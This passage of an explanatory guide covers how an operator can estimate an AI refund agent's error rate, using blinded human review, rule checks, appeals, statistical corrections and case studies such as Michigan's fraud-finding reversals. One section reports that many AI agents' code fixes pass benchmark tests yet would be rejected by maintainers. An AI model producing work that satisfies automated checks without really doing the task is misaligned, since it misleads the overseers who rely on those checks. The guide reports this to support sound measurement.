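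Kappa can be low even when reviewers are careful. After the meeting in Im's study, raw agreement on policy compliance rose from 65 to 74 percent, but kappa stayed at about 0.31 because both annotators passed more episodes and so would have agreed more often by chance. Im therefore also reported Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this effect. But AC1 would be 0.98 for the other grants in the table, which hides the disagreement about errors just as raw agreement does. It is best to publish the four counts along with any summary statistic.

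None of these statistics measures accuracy. Two reviewers who misread a clause in the same way will agree perfectly.

### What reviewers should not see

During a blind review, the screen should not show the verdicts of the rule checks or the model judge, the other reviewer's answers, the result of any appeal, or the file's stratum. A reviewer who knows that a rule check flagged a file will look harder for an error. The screen should also hide the agent's decision until the reviewer has answered the policy question.

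An experiment by Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the order directly. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to three equal groups. Each person read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise. Another saw the recommendation before answering, and the third had no AI. For each person who saw recommendations, six were right and six were deliberately wrong. After exclusions, 148 people remained in the two AI groups:

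| | Judged first | Saw the AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the wrong recommendation completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Final answer correct when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI was right, the small difference was not statistically significant. When it was wrong, people who judged first did about as well as those with no AI, while people who saw the AI's answer first did worse. But even among people who judged first, 10.3 percent of answers changed from right to wrong after a wrong recommendation. So the retailer should use the answer the reviewer saved before seeing the agent's decision.

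Yan's participants were students, and "correct" meant matching an expert panel's answer. Experience reduces the effect of wrong suggestions but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. In both experiments the AI was wrong far more often than the refund agent, so the effect on the refund agent's reviewers may differ in size.

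People can also distrust an AI too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the US Military Academy and the general public, who made an identification before seeing an AI's advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Reviewers like these would mark some of the agent's correct decisions as wrong, so hiding the agent's decision from reviewers protects the estimate from errors caused by too much trust or too much distrust.

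The best argument for showing reviewers an AI's answer comes from a trial by Worledge and colleagues. They gave 66 law students 12 debt cases each, and half the students had an AI tool that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the evidence. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26 percent faster. Those students caught 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much money, compared with 11 of 18 for students without it. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students got right.

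A court may well want such a tool to help decide cases, but an operator measuring an agent's errors has more reason to avoid it, because the tool may make the same mistakes as the agent. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* notes that two journal reviewers who read the same AI assessment can repeat each other's mistakes, so it may be better to give it to only one of them. The retailer could do the same. It could also use software that finds the relevant passages without recommending a verdict. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages cut the time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality.

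Zha and colleagues' system shows how easily the two purposes get mixed. The agent suggests an answer for each case, auditors review every case, and the developers use the auditors' verdicts to correct the agent's rules. This takes almost no extra work, but if auditors see the suggestion first, their verdicts will partly reflect it. Hiding the suggestion on a random sample of cases would show how much it influences them.

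### Testing the reviewers

Reviewers still make some mistakes even when they see only what they should. The operator can reveal these mistakes by mixing seeded cases, which are files with known answers, into the normal queue. Seeded cases should include correct decisions as well as errors, since a reviewer who fails everything would catch every planted error. The retailer has to leave these cases out of the June error rate.

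To test for fatigue, the retailer can place seeded cases at random times and compare how many errors reviewers catch early and late in a shift. It can also give reviewers some of their own files again a few weeks later and count how often their verdicts change. Heavy workloads can also make reviewers miss errors. The Los Angeles court's lawyers spend about four minutes on a case, while the students in the audit averaged 14 minutes. In a random sample of 92 requests, the audit found 6 with defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had rejected none. The students also had a detailed checklist, so time alone may not explain the difference.

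Hindsight can make reviewers think a careful agent was careless. To test for this, the retailer can give half the reviewers the file with the late delivery slip and the other half the same file without it, then ask both groups whether the agent checked the tracking properly. The slip is irrelevant to that question, so if the reviewers who saw it fail the agent more often, hindsight is the likely cause.

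A shared misreading of the policy is harder to detect because adding reviewers does not reveal it. The policy's owner, or someone else who did not train the reviewers, should write the answers to some seeded cases from the policy's text alone. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that errors of interpretation are much harder to catch than slips. When 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports, they caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission.

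Reviewers can also be swayed by the extra work a verdict requires. In the same experiment, participants who had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth had no clear effect. At the retailer, reviewers who have to explain only their fail verdicts will have a similar reason to pass decisions. The form should require a policy clause and a piece of evidence for either verdict, and managers should rate reviewers on seeded cases rather than on how often they agree with colleagues. To test whether the form matters, the retailer can assign two versions at random and compare the fail rates.

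### Correcting the error rate for reviewers' mistakes

When errors are rare, even a few false alarms can greatly inflate the measured error rate. In Worledge and colleagues' trial, law students working without the AI tool rejected about 43 of 204 cases for a disqualifying defect, although only 11 had one. They wrongly rejected about 18 percent of the cases that had no such defect.

Suppose the retailer's reviewers miss 10 percent of errors and wrongly fail 2 percent of correct decisions. The rate they report combines the errors they catch with their false alarms:

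```
observed rate = E × (1 − m) + (1 − E) × f

E = true error rate
m = share of wrong decisions that reviewers pass    = 0.10
f = share of correct decisions that reviewers fail  = 0.02
```

Solving for E gives the Rogan and Gladen correction again, this time for reviewers instead of a model judge:

```
E = (observed rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)
  = (0.0446 − 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.02)
  = 0.0246 ÷ 0.88
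  = 0.0280
```

The true error rate would be 2.80 percent, or about 2,800 errors instead of 4,460. Reviewers would have caught about 2,520 of the real errors and wrongly flagged about 1,940 correct decisions.

The correction changes some strata much more than others. Reviewers failed 2 percent of the 75,000 other grants, the same share they would fail if all those grants were correct, so the estimate of 1,500 errors there would fall to zero. Among flagged decisions, the estimated error rate would rise from 60 to 66 percent, because missed errors outnumber false alarms when most decisions are wrong.

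The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Correct decisions wrongly failed | True rate if reviewers miss 10% of errors | True rate if they miss 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.96% | 5.58% |
| 1% | 3.89% | 4.38% |
| 2% | 2.80% | 3.15% |
| 3% | 1.68% | 1.90% |

Both inputs can be estimated from seeded cases, but a small set gives imprecise estimates. If reviewers wrongly fail 4 of 200 seeded correct decisions, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 percent. The corrected error rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 4.4 percent, even before allowing for sampling error in the original 4.46 percent. The estimated share of missed errors also depends on which kinds of errors the retailer plants. Beck and colleagues' participants missed 18 percent of swapped digits and similar slips but 69 percent of errors of interpretation.

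If experts re-review real decisions, nobody has to invent realistic errors. The experts should read all 166 decisions that reviewers failed, together with a random sample of the passes from each stratum, without knowing which are which. The retailer can then weight the experts' verdicts to estimate the error rate directly, as well as the reviewers' two rates. The five failed files among the other grants deserve particular care because each represents 300 decisions. If the experts overturn all five, the estimated number of errors falls by 1,500. The sample of passes also has to be large, because if the experts reread only 49 of the 245 passes in that stratum, each missed error they find will add 1,500 to the estimate.

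Any mistakes the experts make will remain in the estimate.

### When reviewers disagree because the policy is unclear

Suppose a kettle arrives with a cracked lid but still boils water. The policy allows a refund when damage makes a product "unusable". One reviewer would grant the refund because steam could escape and burn someone, and another would refuse because the kettle works. Neither has overlooked a fact, so a correction for reviewer error does not apply.

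*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate ambiguity in a task from annotators' mistakes. Two people who know the subject and did not help create the reference labels receive the same instructions as the original annotators. They get only a few cases and no time limit, which makes careless mistakes less likely. The retailer can do this with its disputed files. If the new pair agrees and can point to a fact or clause that one of the original reviewers overlooked, the dispute was probably a mistake. If the new pair splits in the same way and both can defend their reading from the text, the policy is probably unclear.

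Consistent verdicts can also hide a gap in the policy. Zha and colleagues found that auditors took the prefix "C:" in a comment to mean that a colleague had approved a change of liability. No document explained this, so anyone working from the written rules would have misjudged those cases. The developers had to add the convention to the rules.

When the retailer settles a dispute, it should record the reason for it: an overlooked fact, a misread clause, a missing record or an unclear policy. If a clause's unclear wording keeps causing disputes, the policy's owner should rewrite it. The reviewers should not settle its meaning by majority vote, because that would create a rule that neither the agent nor the customers can read. In the kettle's case, the policy's owner might define "unusable" as "unsafe or unable to perform its main function".

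The old wording still applies to June's decisions, so the retailer should report the disputed ones as "policy unclear" and give the error rate twice, once counting them all as correct and once counting them all as wrong. Sometimes the owner will want to leave room for judgement because no definition would suit every product. The retailer should then keep reporting both rates, since asking reviewers to agree more often would only hide the disagreement.

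## Testing the three sources against one another

Because the random sample covers all of June's decisions, the retailer can use it to measure how many of the errors the other two sources found:

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the sample | 2,120 | 2,340 | 4,460 |
| Rule checks found | 600 (28%) | 600 (26%) | 1,200 (27%) |
| Appeals found | 980 (46%) | 0 | 980 (22%) |
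| Both found | 277 | 0 | 277 |
| Neither found | 817 (39%) | 1,740 (74%) | 2,557 (57%) |

The overlap is the 277 refusals that a rule check flagged and staff later reversed as errors. Appeals did better than the rule checks on refusals but found no wrongful grants.

These percentages depend on the reviewers being right. If correcting for reviewers' mistakes lowers the total to 2,800 errors, as in the earlier example, the rule checks flagged about 1,320 of them, or 47 percent rather than 27 percent.

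### What each disagreement can mean

For every refusal in the sample, the retailer can set three results side by side. A rule check flagged it or did not. Staff reversed it on appeal, upheld it, or never considered it because the customer did not appeal. A reviewer who knew neither result judged the refusal correct or wrong. That makes twelve combinations, and in eight of them at least two results conflict:

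| Rule check | Appeal | Reviewer | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Reversed | Correct | The reviewer overlooked a fact or misread a clause | Have an expert reread the file, then check the reviewer's similar files |
| Flagged | Upheld | Wrong | Appeals staff deferred to the agent, or knew a fact that the file lacks | Compare the evidence that staff and reviewer had |
| Flagged | Upheld | Correct | The rule is faulty or lacks an exception | Correct the rule and rerun it on the whole month |
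| Flagged | None | Correct | The rule is faulty, or the record is | Read more flags from the same rule |
| Not flagged | Reversed | Wrong | No check covers the clause, or the record lacked a fact | Write the check or store the fact |
| Not flagged | Reversed | Correct | The customer sent a new document, staff made a goodwill payment, or the policy is outdated | Read the reason code, and send repeated cases to the policy's owner |
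| Not flagged | Upheld | Wrong | The reviewer made a mistake, or staff repeated the agent's | Have an expert decide without seeing either verdict |
| Not flagged | None | Wrong | The customer did not contest a real error, or the reviewer raised a false alarm | Confirm the error, then search for others like it |

A "cannot tell" from a rule check or a reviewer needs its own row, because the next step is to find the missing fact.

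The retailer should not settle these conflicts by majority. Suppose the written policy still requires a photograph of any damage, but appeals staff stopped asking for one months ago. A refusal for lack of a photograph will pass both the rule check and human review, but staff will reverse it on appeal. The refusal was correct under the written policy, but only the reversal shows that staff no longer follow that policy.

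Human reviewers should not automatically prevail over software either. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, cites a vendor's experiment in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2 percent of notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 percent. Some of the extra findings may be false alarms, but the clinicians may also have missed many errors.

If an expert rereads only the cases where the sources disagree, any mistakes the sources share will remain, and each correction will make the sources look more accurate. This practice is called discrepancy analysis, and researchers usually advise against it because it gives biased estimates, according to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles on medical tests. The expert should also reread a random sample of the cases where the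 sources agree and apply the usual weighting.

### Michigan's uncontested fraud findings

An operator that counts "no appeal" as a pass can be badly wrong. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer program to identify unemployment fraud and impose penalties. The program predates today's AI agents. The state later reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, and published the results in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

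| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Another 4,955 cases, about 7 percent of the total, had gone through appeals. Anyone who treated the rest as correct would have accepted about 44,000 findings that the state later reversed. The lower rate in the second row does not prove that investigators prevented errors, because the program may have sent them different kinds of cases.

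The Associated Press (2017) reported a higher figure, 93 percent, which it attributed to US congressman Sander Levin, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases. If the final count includes all of those cases, the reversal rate among the program's remaining findings was about 75 percent. Early results from a review don't reliably predict the rest unless the reviewers take the cases in random order.

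The 85 percent is the reversal rate for findings of fraud. According to the agency, most of the people concerned had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. On that account, the share of people whom the state had not overpaid would be much lower.

The reasons for reversal show how one bad rule can outweigh every other cause. In an earlier batch of 14,454 cases that had involved staff, described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the state reversed 6,872:

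| Reason | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information reached the agency after its decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeals body had returned the case | 0.5% |

Averaging made people appear to have earned wages in weeks when they had claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging. A rule check based on the agency's own practice would have passed all of these findings. The agency reversed them unless an employer supplied weekly wages. Employers often didn't, so some findings were reversed for lack of proof, not because evidence showed the person was innocent.

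### An audit of insurers' denials

Michigan re-examined every uncontested finding, but a random sample can also measure what appeals miss. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a random sample of denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. This historical comparison of human review with reversals did not study AI decisions.

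The inspectors sampled 250 refusals to authorise care in advance and 250 refusals to pay for care already given, stratifying by type of request and insurer size. They removed 70 ineligible cases. Coding experts compared the remaining files with the coverage rules, and physicians judged medical need in 162 of them.

| Type of denial | Denials that week | Met the rules | Met the rules, and the insurer reversed the denial within three months |
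|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | 12,273 | 13% | 3% |
| Payment | 160,378 | 18% | 6% |

Reversals therefore corrected only about a quarter of the wrongful prior authorisation denials and a third of the wrongful payment denials. Insurers had reversed every wrongful prior authorisation denial in the sample that somebody appealed, but most people did not appeal. The overturn rates published in 2026 also leave out denials that nobody appealed.

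Some insurers reversed denials while preparing files for the inspectors, who excluded these reversals because the request for files might have prompted them. For the same reason, the retailer should record the result of each appeal before appeals staff learn which files are in the sample.

The inspectors also convened a panel of three physicians whenever one physician found a patient had needed the care. When the physician found no such need, the file went to a panel only if that physician asked for one. The panels were therefore more likely to remove a wrongful denial from the count than to add one, so the 13 percent may be too low.

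Some of the disagreement concerned the rules themselves. For example, one insurer denied an MRI scan because the patient had not first had an X-ray, which Medicare's coverage rules did not require. A check against Medicare's rules would have flagged this denial, but a check against the insurer's own criteria would not. The HHS Office of Inspector General could not determine whether insurers were allowed to add such criteria, because the guidance was too vague.

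### The bias from checking mostly flagged cases

Reviewers can distort the measurement of a rule check by reading flagged decisions more often than others. The retailer's reviewers found 166 errors, and the rule checks had flagged 120 of them, which suggests that the checks catch 72 percent of errors. The true estimate is 27 percent. The raw count is so far off because reviewers read 1 in 10 flagged decisions but only about 1 in 120 of the others. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction. It scales each group back up to its full size:

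```
share of errors caught = F × a ÷ (F × a + U × b)

F = flagged decisions   =  2,000     a = share of them that are wrong = 60%
U = unflagged decisions = 98,000     b = share of them that are wrong = 3.33%

1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 3,260) = 27%
```

The 3.33 percent rate comes from weighting the three unflagged strata. The correction also lowers the checks' apparent rate of false alarms, from 9.6 percent of the correct decisions that people reviewed (80 of 834) to about 0.8 percent of all correct decisions.

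When reviewers find few missed errors, the corrected detection rate is unstable. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these patients and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. The scan's detection rate is 91 percent by the raw counts and 57 percent after correction. If doctors had found one case instead of five among the 40 patients with normal scans, the corrected rate would have been 87 percent.

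Finding no missed cases is even worse, because the formula then gives 100 percent. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100 percent. One missed case would have reduced that figure to 70 percent.

In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) study programs that search electronic health records for a disease. They recommend reviewing every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest. If the sample contains no missed cases, they calculate the largest number of missed cases consistent with that result. In their simulations, raw counts overstated the share of cases caught by an average of 12.9 percentage points, while the weighted estimates were nearly unbiased.

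For the retailer, their margin-of-error calculation gives a range of about 19 to 36 percent around the estimate of 27 percent. Reading all 2,000 flagged decisions would take twice the retailer's budget and barely narrow this range, because almost all the uncertainty comes from errors among the unflagged decisions. The design works best when a check flags few cases.

A subtler bias appears when an operator verifies flagged and unflagged cases by different standards. Using a weaker standard for negative results makes a test look better than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results, but only 57 had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of any later evidence of a clot.

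The retailer would make the same mistake if it had people review only the flagged decisions and assumed the rest were correct unless staff reversed them. The rule checks would then appear to catch 600 of 1,303 errors among refusals, or 46 percent instead of 28 percent. They would appear to catch every error among grants, because nobody appeals a grant.

### Software tests and maintainers' decisions

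Programmers' tests are a kind of rule check, and several studies have compared them with human judgement. SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, runs a set of tests on each fix that an agent proposes. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, to review 296 fixes by AI agents. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

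The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so that an approval rate of 34 percent counts as 50 percent. After this adjustment, the share of the agents' fixes that maintainers would accept was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, compared with 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

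The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good fixes by agents as often as good fixes by people, and never accept bad ones. If they accept some bad ones, the real gap is wider than 24 points. The maintainers also knew the fixes had passed an automated grader, which may have made them more lenient.

Only some of the rejections show a fault in the tests. Maintainers rejected some fixes because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others because the code did not meet the project's style standards, which the tests did not measure. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current agents.

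Tests can reject correct work too. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 failed fixes, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one problem. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4 percent of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others tested for features that the description did not ask for.

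OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model often failed them, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, were flawed. METR's failed fixes came from a wider range of problems. As agents improve, they fail fewer sound tests, so flawed tests cause a growing share of the remaining failures. The retailer should expect the same of its flags. If the agent made half as many of the errors that the rules detect, and the 800 false alarms remained, the share of correct flags would fall from 60 to 43 percent.

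OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, shows how verification bias can enter such work. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and engineers judged 249 of those to be broken. That is 34 percent of the benchmark, but the 445 unflagged tasks did not get the same close review. If a tenth of them were also broken, the figure would be 40 percent.

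### Estimating the total from the overlap

An operator without a random sample can try to estimate the total number of errors from two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Applied to wrongful refusals:

```
total = A × B ÷ C

A = errors that the rule checks found = 600
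B = errors that appeals found         = 980
C = errors that both found            = 277

600 × 980 ÷ 277 = about 2,120
```

Appeals found 277 of the 600 wrongful refusals that the rule checks found, or 46 percent. If appeals also found 46 percent of all wrongful refusals, there were about 2,120 in total, which matches the estimate from the sample.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions that the method needs. The population must not change between the two lists, and the analyst must be able to match cases across them. Every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. Appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other.

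The last two conditions are likely to fail at the retailer. Suppose that both sources are better at finding wrongly refused claims for lost parcels, where the tracking record is clear, than for damaged goods:

| | Lost parcels | Damaged goods | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 1,000 | 1,120 | 2,120 |
| Rule checks found | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Appeals found | 760 | 220 | 980 |
| Both found | 380 | 20 | 400 |
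| Estimate from the overlap | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,470 |

The sources are independent within each kind of claim, and the separate estimates add up to 2,100, which is close to the true total. But if the retailer pools the claims, the overlap of 400 gives an estimate of only 1,470 wrongful refusals, which is 650 too low. Splitting the lists by claim type solves the problem here, but it would not help if the easy and hard cases differed in some way that the retailer had not recorded, such as how confident the customer felt.

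This error cannot be detected from the margin of error. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a slightly adjusted formula that also gives a margin. If the 600 is treated as exact, the formula gives about 2,120 plus or minus 150 for an overlap of 277, and 1,470 plus or minus 65 for an overlap of 400. The second estimate is wrong but looks more precise, because a larger overlap always reduces the margin.

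Sources can also be linked in the opposite direction. If staff corrected many flagged refusals before customers could appeal, the overlap would shrink and the estimate would be too high. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that an analyst with only two lists cannot directly test whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three.

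Both lists must also contain only real errors. If the retailer forgot to remove the 420 reversals that followed new documents, it would calculate 600 × 1,400 ÷ 277, or about 3,030 wrongful refusals. The method cannot estimate wrongful grants, because the list from appeals is empty.

A list drawn at random avoids the problem of dependence. *Prevalence of heroin and methamphetamine male users in the northern Taiwan, 1999–2002* treats people in prison as a random sample of drug users to pair them with hospital patients, which is doubtful because police do not arrest people at random. But the retailer's reviewers did read a random sample within each stratum. If the weighted sample shows that appeals found 46 percent of wrongful refusals, then 980 ÷ 0.46 gives about 2,120, whether or not appeals and rule checks tend to find the same errors.

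### When no source is assumed to be right

All of these calculations take somebody's verdict as correct, whereas latent class analysis treats the correctness of each decision as unknown. It estimates the accuracy of every source from how often each combination of verdicts occurs. Dawid and Skene described an early version in 1979.

For refusals, the three verdicts could be whether a rule check flagged the decision, whether staff reversed it and whether a reviewer failed it. A refusal that nobody appealed counts as "not reversed", but the method does not treat this as a pass, because it estimates how many errors go without a reversal. Three yes-or-no verdicts have eight possible combinations. Their shares must add up to 100 percent, so seven of them are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the true error rate, and two error rates for each source. Each combination supplies an equation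 like this one:

```
share that all three call wrong = E × s1 × s2 × s3 + (1 − E) × a1 × a2 × a3

E  = true error rate
s1, s2, s3 = share of wrong decisions that each source calls wrong
a1, a2, a3 = share of correct decisions that each source calls wrong
```

Two sources would provide only three free shares, too few to estimate five unknowns. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, which applies the method to typhoid tests, gives three tests as the minimum for a single population.

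Multiplying the rates is valid only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Among wrong decisions, the reviewer must be no more likely to miss an error that the rule check missed than one it caught. This assumption fails at the retailer because the programmer and the reviewers work from the same policy text and records.

Suppose the rule check and the reviewers' judgments rest on the same misreading of a clause, so both treat 500 wrongful refusals exactly as they treat correct ones. Staff who understand the clause reverse 200 of the 500 on appeal. The model will classify all 500 refusals as correct and the 200 reversals as mistakes by the appeals staff. Its predictions will still match all eight shares, so testing the model's fit to the data will not reveal the problem.

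*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* reports that this defect is common in similar tests and in tests that all detect severe cases more easily. In one simulation in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a model that assumed independence gave accuracy estimates for two closely related tests that were off by up to 20 percent.

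An analyst can add terms for shared mistakes, but then there are too many unknowns. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* explains that each pair of tests needs two such terms. Three tests would then have 13 unknowns and still only seven free shares to estimate them from, so the analyst has to fix some of the unknowns by assumption. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions about shared mistakes all fitted the data well but gave different estimates of accuracy.

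Adding model judges as extra sources is unlikely to help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two classifiers that return only probabilities, using the same 5,003 items and written criteria for all of them. On the items where one classifier, Jev, was most confident but wrong, 96.0 percent of the language models' verdicts matched its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

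*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) attributes such dependence to shared training data and methods, and shows that without independence the verdicts give only a range for the error rate. To narrow that range, the retailer needs a source that relies on different evidence, such as the carrier's own investigation of a lost parcel. If a clause is disputed, the policy's owner could judge the case from its facts, without seeing how the rule check or the reviewers applied the clause.

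## Choosing the mix and acting on the results

The retailer has combined rule checks, appeals and human review, but many operators use fewer kinds of evidence. Pan and colleagues carried out 20 case studies and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. Of the 31 builders who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74 percent used human checks, 52 percent used model judges and 42 percent used rules. With so few answers, each figure has a margin of error of 15 to 18 points, and many respondents came through the researchers' professional networks.

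In the survey, "human checks" include experts who approve actions in advance and users who notice bad answers, as well as reviewers who read samples. The first two can stop errors, but they don't produce an error rate unless someone also reads a random sample of decisions.

In two of Pan and colleagues' case studies, a model judge scores its confidence in each output, and experts receive the low-confidence outputs plus a random share of the high-confidence ones. One of the two teams runs an insurance agent, for which other feedback comes late. Pan and colleagues don't report how large the random share is or how many errors the experts find in it. There is also no standard method to copy, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor AI systems after release.

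### Five questions to ask about a decision

An operator can choose its evidence by answering five questions about each kind of decision:

1. How much of the policy can a program check? The operator should run every check it has on all decisions, because this costs little. The clauses without a check need human review.
2. Can the person harmed by an error notice it and complain? If not, a lack of complaints means nothing, and somebody has to go looking for errors.
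3. How long do outcomes take? If they arrive too late to limit the harm, the operator needs human review in the meantime and can use the outcomes later to test the reviewers.
4. How severe is an error, and can the operator undo it? If it can't, a person should approve the decision before the agent acts.
5. What does a review cost compared with an error?

The answer to the last question often differs between strata. Suppose a review costs the retailer $5. At June's error rates, finding one error costs about $8 among flagged decisions, $63 among unflagged refusals, $83 among unflagged high-value grants and $250 among the other grants. Reading all 2,000 flagged decisions would cost $10,000 and find about 1,200 errors, which the retailer could then correct. Reading all 75,000 other grants would cost $375,000 and find about 1,500 errors. If those refunds average $40, they total only $60,000. The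 retailer should therefore read every flagged decision if it can, but only a random sample of the other grants, to measure how often they are wrong.

The table applies the questions to four kinds of decision:

| Decision | What matters most | Primary evidence | Check on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Customers who are wrongly paid stay silent, and reviews are cheap | Stratified human review, with rule checks on every decision | The carrier's investigation of a random sample of lost-parcel claims |
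| Coverage denials | Medical need takes judgement, many patients don't appeal, and delay can harm them | Blind review by clinicians of a random sample of denials, within days | Rulings by an independent reviewer, with a reason for each reversal |
| Payment blocks | The block prevents the outcome that would show whether it was right | Chargebacks on small blocked payments that the bank releases at random | Calls to a random sample of cardholders whose larger payments the agent blocked |
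| Code changes | Tests are fast but incomplete, and some faults appear weeks later | Tests on every change, then verified fixes and reverts after 30 and 90 days | Blind review by maintainers of a random sample of changes that passed |

The check in each row uses facts or judgement that the primary evidence lacks. For insurers and banks, the table covers only one type of error, so an insurer also needs a separate sample of approvals, and a bank also has to track the payments its agent lets through.

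### Limits set in advance

Before it sees the results, the retailer should decide which ones will require action, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieved. Suppose it allows at most 12 percent of refusals to be wrong, which would be 2,400 of June's 20,000. The estimate for June is 10.6 percent, but the interval runs from about 8 to 13 percent, so the true rate could be above the limit.

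A limit on the estimate alone would let the agent pass. A limit on the upper end of the interval would not, and it also gives the retailer a reason to review enough cases, since a smaller sample has a wider interval and reaches the limit sooner. But the upper end can exceed the limit just because the sample is small, so the retailer needs a milder response for uncertain results:

| Interval for wrongful refusals | Action |
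|---|---|
| Entirely below 12% | The agent continues as before |
| Includes 12% | The agent gets no new powers, and people review a fixed number of further refusals |
| Entirely above 12% | A person approves each refusal before the customer receives it |

The retailer has to fix the number of further reviews in advance, because if it kept adding reviews until the interval fell below 12 percent, it would sometimes stop when chance had made the estimate too low. To bring the upper end of June's interval below the limit, it would need about 1,600 reviewed refusals instead of 500, assuming the estimate stayed at 10.6 percent.

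The retailer should set the limit according to how much harm it is willing to cause. Jarmak discusses a practitioner's proposal to give an agent more freedom once people approve about 95 percent of its actions unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports that figure. Approval rates can also rise because reviewers are rushed. If more proposals pass unchanged while rollbacks also increase, Jarmak treats this as a reason not to give the agent more freedom.

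Severe errors need a separate limit. One confirmed refund to a stranger's account should be enough to stop payments of that kind until somebody finds the cause.

### Repairing past decisions

An error found in the sample has usually also occurred in decisions that nobody reviewed. Suppose that in 8 of the 32 errors among unflagged refusals, the agent refused a damage claim because the photograph didn't show the packaging, although the policy asks only for a photograph of the damage. Each of these reviews represents 47.5 decisions, so the agent probably made about 380 such refusals in June, with a range of roughly 160 to 740.

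The retailer should search all its refusals for this reason, decide those claims again and pay the customers who are owed money, without waiting for them to appeal. It can also check the search results against the estimate from the sample. If the search finds only 100 cases, it is probably missing many, perhaps because the agent worded its reason in several ways.

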